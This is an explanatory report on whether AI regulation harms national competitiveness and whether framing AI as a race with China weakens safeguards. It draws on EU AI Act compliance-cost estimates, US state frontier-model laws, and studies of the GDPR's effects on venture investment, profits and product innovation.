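# How AI regulation affects national competitiveness, and whether competitive framing weakens safeguards

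## What do competitiveness, AI regulation and an AI race mean?

AI regulation is the laws and official orders that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Critics of strict regulation argue that it makes a country lose investment, firms or its technical lead, above all to China. Others worry that fear of losing to a rival will lead governments and companies to give up protections that people need.

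On Saturday, 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies should make their models more capable at a slower rate. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the call. Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported a more controlled pace. On Sunday, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. According to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), Trump replied that the United States leads China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

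Trump said that the government could put up guardrails, but he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and held that winning would help to deal with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also wanted some safety measures, provided that the country stayed ahead of China. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, wanted Congress to act to slow development. The same month, Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. The accord rests largely on voluntary steps such as safety audits, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

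Trump's remark is an instance of race framing, which means describing AI development as a contest between nations that one side will win and the other lose. This framing assumes that the contestants are nations, although companies build most of the models. It also assumes that the loser cannot catch up after a certain point, and that one side's gain is the other's loss. People can use the word "race" without framing AI this way. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, also spoke of a race with China, but he did so to urge both countries to slow down together. Race framing would be correct if the first country to reach some level of AI could then keep every other country from reaching it. In that case, a delay of a few months could matter a great deal.

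### Two separate claims

This report tests whether AI rules harm national competitiveness and whether framing AI development as a race weakens safeguards. People often argue about both claims at once, but neither follows from the other. Safeguards here are the legal duties and company practices that prevent harm, such as testing, incident reporting, limits on access and delays to release.

Whether AI regulation affects competitiveness and whether race framing weakens safeguards are separate questions. Even if rules cost a country almost nothing, legislators who believe they are losing a race may repeal them, which would do harm for no economic gain. If rules are expensive, race framing could still leave safeguards intact, or even strengthen some of them if fear of a rival led a government to insist that companies protect their models from theft. Answering the first question takes data on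 firms, investment and models, while answering the second takes evidence of why officials and executives decided as they did.

The second claim is harder to establish because worries about cost and talk of a race tend to appear together. In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis signed a broad AI law in 2024 despite reservations that it would hamper innovation in the state, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). He signed a narrower replacement in May 2026. By then, the 2024 law faced suits from the Justice Department and from Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A governor's worry about local innovation is an argument from competitiveness, but it doesn't depend on believing in a race with China. Attributing the change to race framing would require further evidence of why the people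 who made it did so.

### What a country can be competitive at

National competitiveness is a country's ability to develop, attract, sell and use AI as well as its rivals do. The most careful official framework for measuring it is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and inquiries for Congress. GAO counts a country as competitive if it does at least as well as other nations at reaching a chosen economic, societal or strategic outcome. An analyst therefore has to name the outcome before asking who is ahead. The definition also allows ties, so several countries can be competitive at the same time. In this it differs from race framing, although GAO itself writes of an "AI race".

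Some gains come at a rival's expense. GAO gives the example of a country that attracts top researchers from abroad, strengthening itself and weakening the country they left. Other gains are mutual. In October 2025, the United States and Japan agreed to align their AI standards, and shared standards make it easier for firms from either country to sell in both.

Five measures come up again and again in the dispute over regulation:

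- **The best models.** This is the lead in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and it is the most natural reading of Trump's claim to be "leading China".
- **Investment and new firms.** Private money dominates in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, against about $20.4 billion in federal contracts and grants over the whole period from 2013 to 2024.
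- **Adoption across the economy.** A country can gain from AI that others invented. GAO warns that nations which concentrate on development may miss the long-term benefits of deployment, its word for putting AI to practical use.
- **Influence over standards.** If other countries adopt a nation's technical standards or legal rules, its firms need to change less in order to sell abroad.
- **Military use.** GAO cites a US Air Force demonstration in which an AI system piloted a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft and picked out enemy launchers during a simulated strike.

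A country's rank can change with what is measured, and sometimes with how it is counted. Stanford HAI counts 85 state-owned or state-backed AI supercomputers in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America. China is far ahead on that count, but privately owned clusters hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity, so the count is a better indicator of the state's role than of total computing power.

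GAO sorts the causes of success into four "pillars": science and technology, human capital, governance, and economy. Regulation falls under governance. GAO also separates drivers, which help cause an outcome, from signals, which show progress towards it. For example, research spending is a driver of better models, and the share of businesses that use AI is a signal of adoption. This distinction helps avoid a common mistake in international rankings, treating the number of AI laws as a measure of regulatory burden. GAO lists that number as a possible signal, but notes that countries pass AI laws to speed up innovation as well as to provide oversight, and that a count does not show whether the laws work.

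GAO takes no side on whether regulation helps or hurts. Overly prescriptive rules can discourage innovation because they are burdensome to comply with, and uncertainty about future policy can stifle it. Clear rules can give investors confidence, and public distrust of AI can limit sales and use.

Whether a rule harms competitiveness can depend on how competitiveness is measured. Suppose a country requires every company selling software that sorts job applications to test it for bias and keep records of the results. Sellers now spend more and launch later, and a start-up with little cash may not launch at all, so the country does worse on investment and new firms. But adoption rises, because a large employer that had avoided such software for fear of lawsuits can now buy a tested product. If other countries copy the test, domestic sellers already meet it when they export. The country's position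 in frontier models hardly changes, because the rule does not affect the companies that train them.

### Four kinds of AI rule

The word "regulation" covers rules that fall on different companies for different reasons.

Rules on products and uses apply to what an AI system does, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or guiding a surgical robot. They cover a very large number of firms, including many that buy AI and have never trained a model.

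Rules on frontier developers apply to the few companies that train the most powerful models, whatever their customers later do with them. New York's RAISE Act, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties only on developers whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). Such laws mostly require disclosure. Even the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

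Content rules govern what a system may produce and how companies must label it. They include requirements to label synthetic images and bans on sexual deepfakes, and in China they also cover political speech.

Export controls restrict what a country's firms may sell abroad, mainly advanced chips. They hurt domestic chipmakers, which lose customers, and foreign developers, which lose computing power. Politicians who oppose domestic AI rules because they fear China can therefore favour strict export controls for the same reason. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties in Congress pushed for tighter chip controls that month.

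Evidence about one kind of AI rule does not automatically apply to another. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads an American technology trade association, argued in December 2026 that inconsistent state requirements burden small businesses most. This is plausible for rules on content and uses, and Schruers's own example was a conflict between state laws on age verification. It is a weak objection to a law whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that also distinguished between kinds of rules. It would have let states continue regulating how people use AI but barred them for three years from regulating how companies build it.

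### The law in December 2026

The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes the European Union as a rights-oriented regulator, the United States as market-driven and China as state-led. These labels are a fair first guide. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* also cites another scholar, Wenlong Li, who objects that they hide conflicts within each system and the gap between written rules and enforcement.

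**European Union.** The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk and bans nine practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, "nudification" apps, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026. The EU has postponed duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring until December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

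The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the Trump administration has acted through executive orders, export controls and the voluntary accord of September. A December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and incident reports and would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lawmakers have not settled whether federal law should override state law (preemption).

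In the United States, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). Both laws take effect at the start of 2027; New York's shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and Illinois's adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

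China regulates AI through a series of targeted measures, and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, takes the lead. Providers must label synthetic content. An April 2026 guideline calls for internal ethics committees and for expert review of high-risk systems, such as those that can sway public opinion. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, brought AI into national law for the first time. It provides for both state support for research and stronger risk assessment.

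### How researchers estimate what a rule did

If investment falls after a country passes a law, the law may be the cause, or investment might have fallen anyway. Researchers cannot observe the same country without the law, so they have to estimate what would have happened without it. Most of the economic evidence on regulation and competitiveness comes from three methods of making that estimate.

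*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one over the same period:

effect = (regulated after − regulated before) − (unregulated after − unregulated before)

Suppose that funding deals for start-ups fall from 100 to 90 a month in the regulated country and rise from 100 to 105 in the other. The estimated effect of the law is −10 − 5, or 15 deals a month lost. This estimate can mislead because it assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the law. If American start-ups were about to boom for unrelated reasons, the method would wrongly attribute the gap created by their boom to the European rule. Researchers usually check that the two groups moved together before the law, which helps but cannot prove that they would have continued to do so.

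*Synthetic control* suits cases where no single country makes a good comparison. The researcher takes a weighted average of several unregulated countries, say 50% Canada, 30% Japan and 20% South Korea, with weights chosen so that the average closely tracks the regulated country in the years before the rule. The gap that opens between them afterwards is the estimated effect. But that gap also includes the effects of anything else that happened only to the regulated country, such as a jump in energy prices, and these can't average out when only one country is regulated.

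An *event study* measures how far a company's share price departs from its usual relationship with the market in the days around an announcement. If the market rises by 1% when a rule is announced, and a company whose shares usually match the market falls by 2%, the "abnormal" return is −3%, and investors presumably expect the rule to cost the company money. Share prices respond only to news, so if investors saw an expensive rule coming months earlier, its formal adoption may barely move prices, and a reader can underestimate the rule's cost.

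## How can rules raise or lower a country's competitiveness?

Difference-in-differences and the other methods can show that a rule reduced investment, but not how. The remedy depends on the mechanism. If start-ups cannot afford an audit, a government can pay for part of it. If investors are waiting to find out what a law means, clear guidance may help much more than a subsidy. Rules can also make a country more competitive, though these gains often come through different firms and take longer to appear.

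### Money, staff and time

Compliance takes money and staff that a company could have used for research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) rejects the overall case for deregulation but lists this among the industry's main arguments, along with delay and the loss of talent and capital to other countries. A rule adds only the cost of work that a company would not have done otherwise. A careful company, for example, would test its software for accuracy anyway.

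Compliance probably diverts few resources from developers of frontier models. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo on the EU's draft rules for general-purpose models, assumed that five employees would work full time for three months to make one model compliant. That is 15 months of staff time, a small expense for a company that can afford to train such a model, even with the addition of outside evaluations.

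The delay a rule causes can cost companies more than the paperwork it requires. Some of the best evidence comes from medical devices, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many of them before sale. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device in a new category spent 34% longer in approval than the devices that followed it, a difference of 7.2 months. Stern estimated that such a delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. A seven-month delay could hurt an AI company more, since a better model may appear in that time. But only rules that make companies wait have this effect. The American state laws on frontier models mostly require disclosure, whereas the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to complete an assessment before selling them.

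*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) offers stronger evidence against approval rules. It compares types of medical device whose rules the FDA loosened with types whose rules it left unchanged. Loosening led to more and better inventions, brought in new firms and lowered the price of procedures that used the devices. Innovation increased most among small firms and those with little experience of regulation. A summary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that deregulation can make products safer. However, these were established types of device, and the FDA had had years to learn their dangers. The findings are therefore a good reason to relax old rules as regulators gain experience, but a weaker guide to regulating new products.

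### What one high-risk system costs

Fixed costs hurt small firms most. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission, gives the most detailed estimate for AI. It estimates the cost of selling one high-risk system under the draft AI Act. The largest item was a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. A firm without one would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set it up and get its first product assessed. It would then pay €71,400 a year, of which €62,400 is the salary of one full-time employee and the rest is for an annual audit.

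To see what smaller firms would pay, Renda and colleagues treated half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed and let the other half rise with the number of staff, up to 100:

first-year cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (staff ÷ 100)

At the low end of the range, the fixed cost is €167,100 and the variable cost is €97,300. A ten-person firm therefore pays €167,100 + €9,730, or about €177,000. Doing the same for the high end and for larger firms gives these figures:

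| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

The ten-person firm pays six to seven times as much per employee as the firm of 100. The formula does not cover larger companies, but the fixed part alone, €167,100, would come to less than €17 per employee in a firm of 10,000, compared with €16,710 in the ten-person firm.

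The example assumes that the firm has no quality system, makes one product and pays an outside body to assess it. It leaves out legal advice, for which Renda and colleagues found rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour, and the sales a firm loses while it waits for a certificate. But it may overstate staff costs by including a full-time compliance officer, since a real ten-person firm might hire somebody for two days a week. A company with many products also pays far less for each, because documenting and reviewing each later product costs only €13,000 to €37,500.

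These numbers became the subject of a political dispute. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, told small businesses to expect costs of up to €400,000 and put the cost to the European economy at more than €30 billion by 2025. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), Voss, a member of the European Parliament, calculated that a €400,000 cost would take 40% of the profit of a firm with a turnover of €10 million and a 10% profit margin. CEPS, the think tank that led the Commission's study, had already objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that only a firm with no quality system would bear the full cost of creating one.

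CEPS was right about later years, when upkeep would take about 7% of that firm's profit. But €400,000 is very close to the study's upper estimate of first-year costs for a firm with 100 employees, so the critics had quoted roughly the study's worst case. The €30 billion figure is much harder to defend because it applied a 17% compliance cost to all AI investment. Under the study's estimate, only about a tenth of systems would count as high-risk, and many firms already do some of what the law requires. The study's yearly estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €4.4 billion, including assessments and using its highest forecast of investment.

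The estimate in the Commission's official impact assessment is lower still because it omits the quality system. Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already have one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That is a fair assumption for a maker of surgical robots but not for a start-up that sells recruitment software. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act*, therefore warn readers to treat the impact assessment and the study behind it as separate sources. In 2025, the German AI Association estimated that compliance would cost €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is higher than the study's figure for every year after the first.

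### Why doubt delays investment

Regulatory uncertainty is doubt about what a rule will require, when it will apply or how officials will enforce it. It can hold back investment even when the rule turns out to be mild.

Uncertainty about a coming law can delay investment even if the average return stays the same. Suppose a start-up can spend €1 million, which it can't recover, on a product that will be worth €1.8 million under a lenient law and €0.4 million under a strict one, and the two are equally likely. If it builds now, the product will be worth €1.1 million on average, an expected profit of €100,000. If it waits and builds only under a lenient law, it makes €800,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, an expected profit of €400,000. It will therefore wait unless the delay costs more than €300,000. If the government had already settled on a rule under which the product was certain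 to be worth €1.1 million, the firm would gain nothing by waiting and would build at once.

Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, reviewed the research and concluded that uncertainty harms innovation more consistently than regulation itself, whose effects were mixed and depended on context. Medical devices are one of their main examples. The extra wait for approval of the first device in a category shrank when regulators issued objective guidance, and Stern found that a device's technical novelty explained little of its approval time. Much of the delay therefore came from the lack of a settled procedure. Kwon, Youtie and colleagues, in *How does regulatory uncertainty shape the innovation process*, found a similar pattern in nanomedicine, where uncertainty about the FDA's approach slowed the move from research to practical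 applications.

The broadest study, *What Affects Innovation More* (Bhattacharya, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), directly compares the effects of policy and uncertainty on patenting in 43 countries from 1976 to 2010. It uses national elections as a measure of uncertainty, and whether the government was left-wing, centrist or right-wing as a measure of policy. Patenting fell after elections, most of all in industries that depend on innovation, and the result held for close presidential races, whose outcome firms could not have predicted. The government's political leaning made no difference on average. This is good evidence that uncertainty harms innovation, but it doesn't show that strict rules are harmless, because a left-wing government may regulate technology lightly.

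Studies of American elections for state governor give more mixed results. Jens (2017), in *Political Uncertainty and Investment*, found that firms' investment fell by 5% before these elections, and by up to 15% among the most exposed firms. But Atanassov, Julio and Leng (2024), in *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty*, found that close races raised spending on research and development, especially in high-tech and politically sensitive industries. Their explanation is that research, unlike a factory, gives a firm the option to expand later, whatever the political outcome. Bhattacharya and colleagues, by contrast, found that research spending fell with uncertainty. AI is both high-tech and politically sensitive, so it's quite possible that doubt about the law delays product launches and data centres without affecting research.

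Loosening the rules can create uncertainty too. Vinals Musquera and Brennen argue that Trump's order against state AI laws may itself disrupt innovation, because companies can't tell which laws the courts will uphold.

### Leaving, or staying away

A company may respond to a rule by moving. According to Abiri, OpenAI told the British government that investment and talent would go to places whose rules encourage AI development. Abiri also cites a survey by the industry group Tech Nation in which 43% of British founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Founders who consider moving may not do so, however, and Tech Nation also pointed to shortages of skilled staff and of capital for growing firms.

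Economists have studied this effect longest in environmental policy, where they call it the pollution haven hypothesis. In the OECD's account, it predicts that parts of a regulated industry will move abroad or close because of foreign competition. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, reviewed the evidence and found short-run losses in trade, jobs, plant location and productivity, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but these losses were small relative to general trends in production. Software can move more easily than a steelworks, so the comparison may understate the risk for AI. A more worrying result comes from Nathan Falk and Cameron Shelton's study of close governors' races, which found, according to an American Economic Association summary, that political uncertainty can drive manufacturers' investment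 out of a state permanently.

Whether a company can avoid a rule by moving depends on what the rule covers. A limit on the data that developers may copy while training a model applies where the training happens, so a company can avoid it by training elsewhere. A rule on products applies to everyone who sells in the market, so a company that moves its headquarters from Berlin to Boston must still comply to sell in Germany. It can avoid the rule only by withholding the product from Germany. That slows adoption there, but it does not take a developer away from the country, and it may leave customers to a local rival.

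### Who bears the cost

For the same reason, a cost to firms is not automatically a national loss. If foreign firms make 70% of a country's AI sales and a new rule raises every seller's costs by 2%, foreign firms bear most of the direct cost, and no domestic firm falls behind them at home. Europe's data protection law, for instance, reduced profits at exposed firms across 61 countries, according to research that Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite.

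The country can still lose in other ways. Sellers may pass the cost on, so that domestic hospitals and banks pay more for AI than their foreign competitors do. Even though the law treats all firms alike, fixed costs are a heavier burden on domestic firms if they are small and their foreign rivals are large. And if a rule covers how companies develop AI within the country, domestic developers bear its cost when they compete in export markets, while their foreign rivals do not. A fair estimate of the national loss has to include these effects and subtract the harm the rule prevents.

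### How rules can help

In 1991 the American business scholar Michael Porter argued that strict environmental standards could lead firms to innovate, an idea now called the Porter hypothesis. He and Claas van der Linde wrote in 1995 that "innovation offsets" could partly or more than fully cover the cost of compliance. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), a review supported by regulators and by companies including Amazon and Microsoft, describes three versions of the hypothesis. In the narrow version, regulation only changes the direction of innovation. In the weak version, it leads to some additional innovation. In the strong version, regulation makes firms, and perhaps the whole economy, more productive.

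Critics object that a profit-seeking firm would already have made any innovation that pays for itself. Defenders reply that habit keeps firms from looking, and that going first is risky when competitors can copy whatever works. A rule that binds every firm removes the advantage of waiting for another to try first.

The evidence favours the narrow and weak versions over the strong one. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that environmental rules led to innovation in clean technology, but the benefits did not appear to outweigh the costs. Meyers and de Streel also judge the narrow and weak versions reasonably well supported. They cite newer work in favour of the strong version, including analyses that pool many studies, but call it controversial. They found very little research on whether any version holds for digital rules, and they doubt that the results from green technology will carry over, because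 digital innovation moves faster and often comes from unexpected firms. A carbon price works when a factory has a cleaner process to switch to, and an AI rule would need a similar alternative, such as a safer design that customers also prefer.

Abiri is more optimistic and cites IBM, which reported that standards for recording where data came from led to a 58% cut in the time needed to clear outside data for use. But a company that gains this much from a practice has good reason to adopt it without a law. Abiri's more useful example is Britain's financial regulator, which lets firms test products under supervision in a "sandbox". This cut the average time to authorisation by 40%, which suggests that a regulator can reduce the delays its own rules cause, though not that the rules themselves speed up innovation.

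Rules can also increase demand. A hospital that can't tell a reliable diagnostic tool from a poor one may buy neither. If an independent body checks both, the maker of the better tool can charge for its quality. Meyers and de Streel argue that Europe's CE mark, which shows that a product meets the requirements for sale in the EU, helped European makers of medical and industrial equipment in this way. Measured gains for digital products are modest. Vinals Musquera and Brennen report that some privacy rules slightly improved consumer trust.

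Common standards can help competitiveness by creating a larger market. In the early 1990s Europe required mobile networks to use the GSM standard, while the United States let several standards compete. Meyers and de Streel credit the requirement with helping Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders. However, a government that picks a standard too early may lock in an inferior technology. For AI, a standard published in August 2026 sets out what a quality management system needs under the AI Act, according to EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026). The standard should reduce uncertainty about the largest item in the cost estimates.

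Clear liability works in a similar way. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model, retrains it on its own customers and then wrongly refuses loans, either the bank or the developer could be responsible. Renda and colleagues also found it unclear whether the buyer or the developer had to show that a system complied with the planned law, even when the buyer had not changed the system. CSIS's *Moving Beyond the Regulation/Deregulation Trap* argues that such gaps matter because firms can insure against a known risk but cannot plan for an unknown one. The argument is sound, but there is little direct evidence that clearer liability has increased the use of AI.

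Finally, firms that have learned to comply with rules have an advantage over those that have not. This follows from Rogers's finding that inexperienced firms gained most when the FDA loosened its rules. The advantage benefits a country only if its own firms have the experience and other markets adopt similar rules, as when EU rules spread abroad through the "Brussels effect". The most experienced firm in the home market may be a large foreign company with a large legal department.

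### What each channel predicts

Several of these explanations could account for a fall in start-up funding after a new law, so the total alone is not enough to tell them apart. Timing and firm size are more informative. Uncertainty should reduce funding mainly before a rule applies, with the effect fading as guidance appears, while fixed costs should keep deterring small firms for as long as the rule lasts.

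| Channel | What the evidence should show if the effect is large |
|---|---|
| Diverted money and staff | Regulated firms spend less on research for as long as the rule applies |
| Slower release | Products arrive later in the regulated market, and the first of each kind waits longest |
| Fixed costs | Fewer small firms enter, and large firms gain market share |
| Uncertainty | Investment falls before the rule applies and recovers after regulators issue guidance |
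| Relocation | Firms move the regulated activity abroad but keep selling in the country |
| Withheld products | Customers cannot buy products that are on sale elsewhere, and adoption lags |
| Porter hypothesis, weak form | Firms produce new inventions that help them to meet the rule |
| Porter hypothesis, strong form | Regulated firms become more productive than similar unregulated firms |
| Trust and clear liability | Cautious buyers, such as hospitals and banks, adopt more AI |
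| Common standards | Firms sell the same product in more countries |
| Experience of compliance | Domestic firms gain sales abroad when other countries adopt similar rules |

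## What did Europe's data protection law do to investment and innovation?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. An organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and must state its purpose in advance. It must also let people see, correct and delete the data it holds on them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger.

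The GDPR is the most studied precedent for AI rules, partly because it took effect on one day across a large market and economists can compare Europe with the United States, which has no general federal privacy law. But the GDPR also binds American companies that serve Europeans, so part of the comparison group is regulated too, and a difference-in-differences estimate may understate the law's effect. Johnson (2022), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, lists the lack of a suitable control group among the main difficulties, along with uneven compliance and enforcement. Most but not all of the studies Johnson reviewed found that the law harmed firms. France's data protection authority, CNIL, observes in its summary of the event *GDPR: What Economic Impact?* that researchers have concentrated on what compliance costs businesses and have said much less about what people gain from better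 privacy.

### American venture capital

The best-known evidence on investment comes from Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* They collected data on 97,717 start-up investments made from 2014 to 2019 in the United States and 24 European countries, including Britain. They compared European and American deals before and after May 2018, grouping them by who invested. The lead investor usually puts in the most money and does most of the checking on the start-up.

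| European deals | Comparison group of American deals | Change in number | Change in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by a US investor | Led by an EU investor | −20.6% | −13.2% |
| US investors only | US investors only | −19.3% | −15.2% |
| Led by an EU investor | Led by a US investor | −13.0% | −4.5% |
| EU investors only | EU investors only | −8.8% | −5.7% |

The first row shows the main result, a fall of 21% in the number of deals and 13% in their value. The second row is a cleaner test because it compares American investors' deals in Europe with their deals at home, and the result is almost the same.

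*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary by NBER, the American research organisation that issued the paper, reports that deals by EU investors did not fall significantly. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The fall in deals led by EU investors misses that threshold, but the fall in deals with only EU investors meets it. European investors therefore probably pulled back too, though by less.

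Jia and colleagues estimate that American investment fell by about $1.6 billion a year. This figure comes from a broader group of deals, those with any US investor, whose value fell by 10%, or $5.5 million a month for the average country. They multiplied that monthly loss by 24 countries and 12 months. The 10% estimate is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the dollar figure is much less certain than the fall in the number of deals.

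American-led deals fell by about 25% among data-related start-ups, compared with 15% among others. They also fell more among start-ups raising money for the first time (23%) than among those whose earlier lead investor was investing again (16%).

The timing of the fall in investment suggests that uncertainty caused much of it. Jia and colleagues found no significant fall in deals during the two years between the law's adoption and its enforcement. Deals involving US investors then fell by as much as 26% in the first ten months, and were still about 15% down at the end of 2019. Many start-ups relied on large platforms such as Google and Facebook, which announced how they would comply only around May 2018, so uncertainty was greatest when enforcement began. American investors adapted in part by joining deals led by European investors.

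Jia and Wagman, two of the paper's authors, declared support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a technology policy group. They and Jin also wrote the main earlier study, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), so the two papers are not independent confirmation of each other.

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), a partly different team, revised the 2025 paper under the same title and used a stricter design. They compare data-heavy industries with less exposed ones in Europe, do the same in the United States, and subtract the US difference from the European one. This removes anything that affected all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. Deals that included US investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% in Europe's data-heavy industries, relative to the comparison groups.

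Even this design can't remove the effect of a boom among data-heavy start-ups that occurred only in America. In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review of the research, Martin and von Grafenstein note that American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while Europe's stagnated. They raise this as an objection to a study of cloud computing, which found that by 2020 European firms stored 26% less data than American ones, relative to earlier trends. The same boom could have drawn American venture capital back from Europe. But a growing boom should have widened the gap through 2019, and the gap narrowed. The GDPR is therefore the more likely cause of the sudden early fall, while the boom may explain some of the gap that remained.

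### Profits

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), a widely quoted study, compared firms across 61 countries that were more and less exposed to the EU market. Citi, the bank that funded the research, reported the result as an 8% fall in profits and a 2% fall in sales among companies targeting the EU. Vinals Musquera and Brennen still cited those figures in April 2026.

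The peer-reviewed version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), found much smaller effects. It used data on 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries outside the EU and measured exposure by the share of an industry's output that went to EU consumers. Across all industries, neither profits nor sales changed significantly. Among technology firms, greater exposure was associated with a 2.1% fall in profits but no fall in sales, which suggests that the law raised costs without driving customers away. One-off expenses and wage bills rose, but ordinary operating expenses did not.

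The fall in profits was no longer significant from 2019, and Frey and Presidente think most of the cost was temporary. This is plausible, but only about 5% of their observations come from 2019, so a lasting effect could easily have gone undetected. They also don't claim that the GDPR caused the fall.

The study's main limitation for judging Europe's competitiveness is that its headline estimate leaves out European firms. It shows that the GDPR reduced foreign companies' profits too, which is a reason to doubt that the whole burden fell on Europe. A separate test on EU firms alone showed the same pattern of lower profits and unchanged sales. Smaller companies appear to have been hit harder, since the fall in profits was significant among firms with below-average assets but not among larger ones.

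### New products

Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, studied 6,190 German firms between 2011 and 2020. They asked managers whether data protection rules had affected their innovation, and compared firms that reported an effect with similar firms that did not. In the affected firms, the share of sales from products new to the firm but already on the market ("incremental" innovations) rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share from products new to the market ("radical" innovations) fell by 0.9 points. The combined share did not change significantly.

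The share of radical products fell by 3 percentage points in firms under 16 years old and by 1.6 points in firms with fewer than 20 employees, but did not change significantly in larger firms. Firms over 30 years old sold more new products overall. One weakness is that the study relied on managers to report whether the law affected their firms, and managers whose ambitious projects had failed may have been more likely to blame the law.

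Blind and colleagues think the GDPR forced firms to tidy up their data, which showed them ways to improve existing products but left less money and time for new ones. In a 2020 survey of German technology and knowledge-intensive service firms, 36% said that reviewing their systems had improved their IT routines, though 68% said compliance took more effort. Martin and von Grafenstein offer the less favorable explanation that a firm that changed a product only to make it legal might report an incremental innovation, even if no customer would pay more for it. This would explain why firms that called the law an obstacle also reported more incremental sales. Both effects probably occurred, since the few firms that said the law had helped them increased their total sales of new products by 3.9 points.

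Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of apps left Google's Play store after the law took effect and that the arrival of new ones halved, but this more dramatic finding is unreliable. Martin and von Grafenstein object that Google was removing low-quality apps at the time, and that Apple's store showed no comparable exits.

The GDPR also created demand for new technology. Martin and von Grafenstein trace an industry of compliance software to the law, but much of that industry developed in the United States. Frey and Presidente found more privacy-related patents among non-EU firms that bought digital services from Europe, but no change in the total number of patents, so the law seems to have redirected these firms' innovation without increasing it. The new technology did little for Europe's competitive position because much of the benefit went to other countries.

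The small gains in consumer trust that Vinals Musquera and Brennen report may also favour established companies. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a well-known firm that had to ask its customers for consent again. The share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 3.5% let the firm share their data with others. A start-up with few customers often depends on data that other companies collected, so it gains little from this kind of trust.

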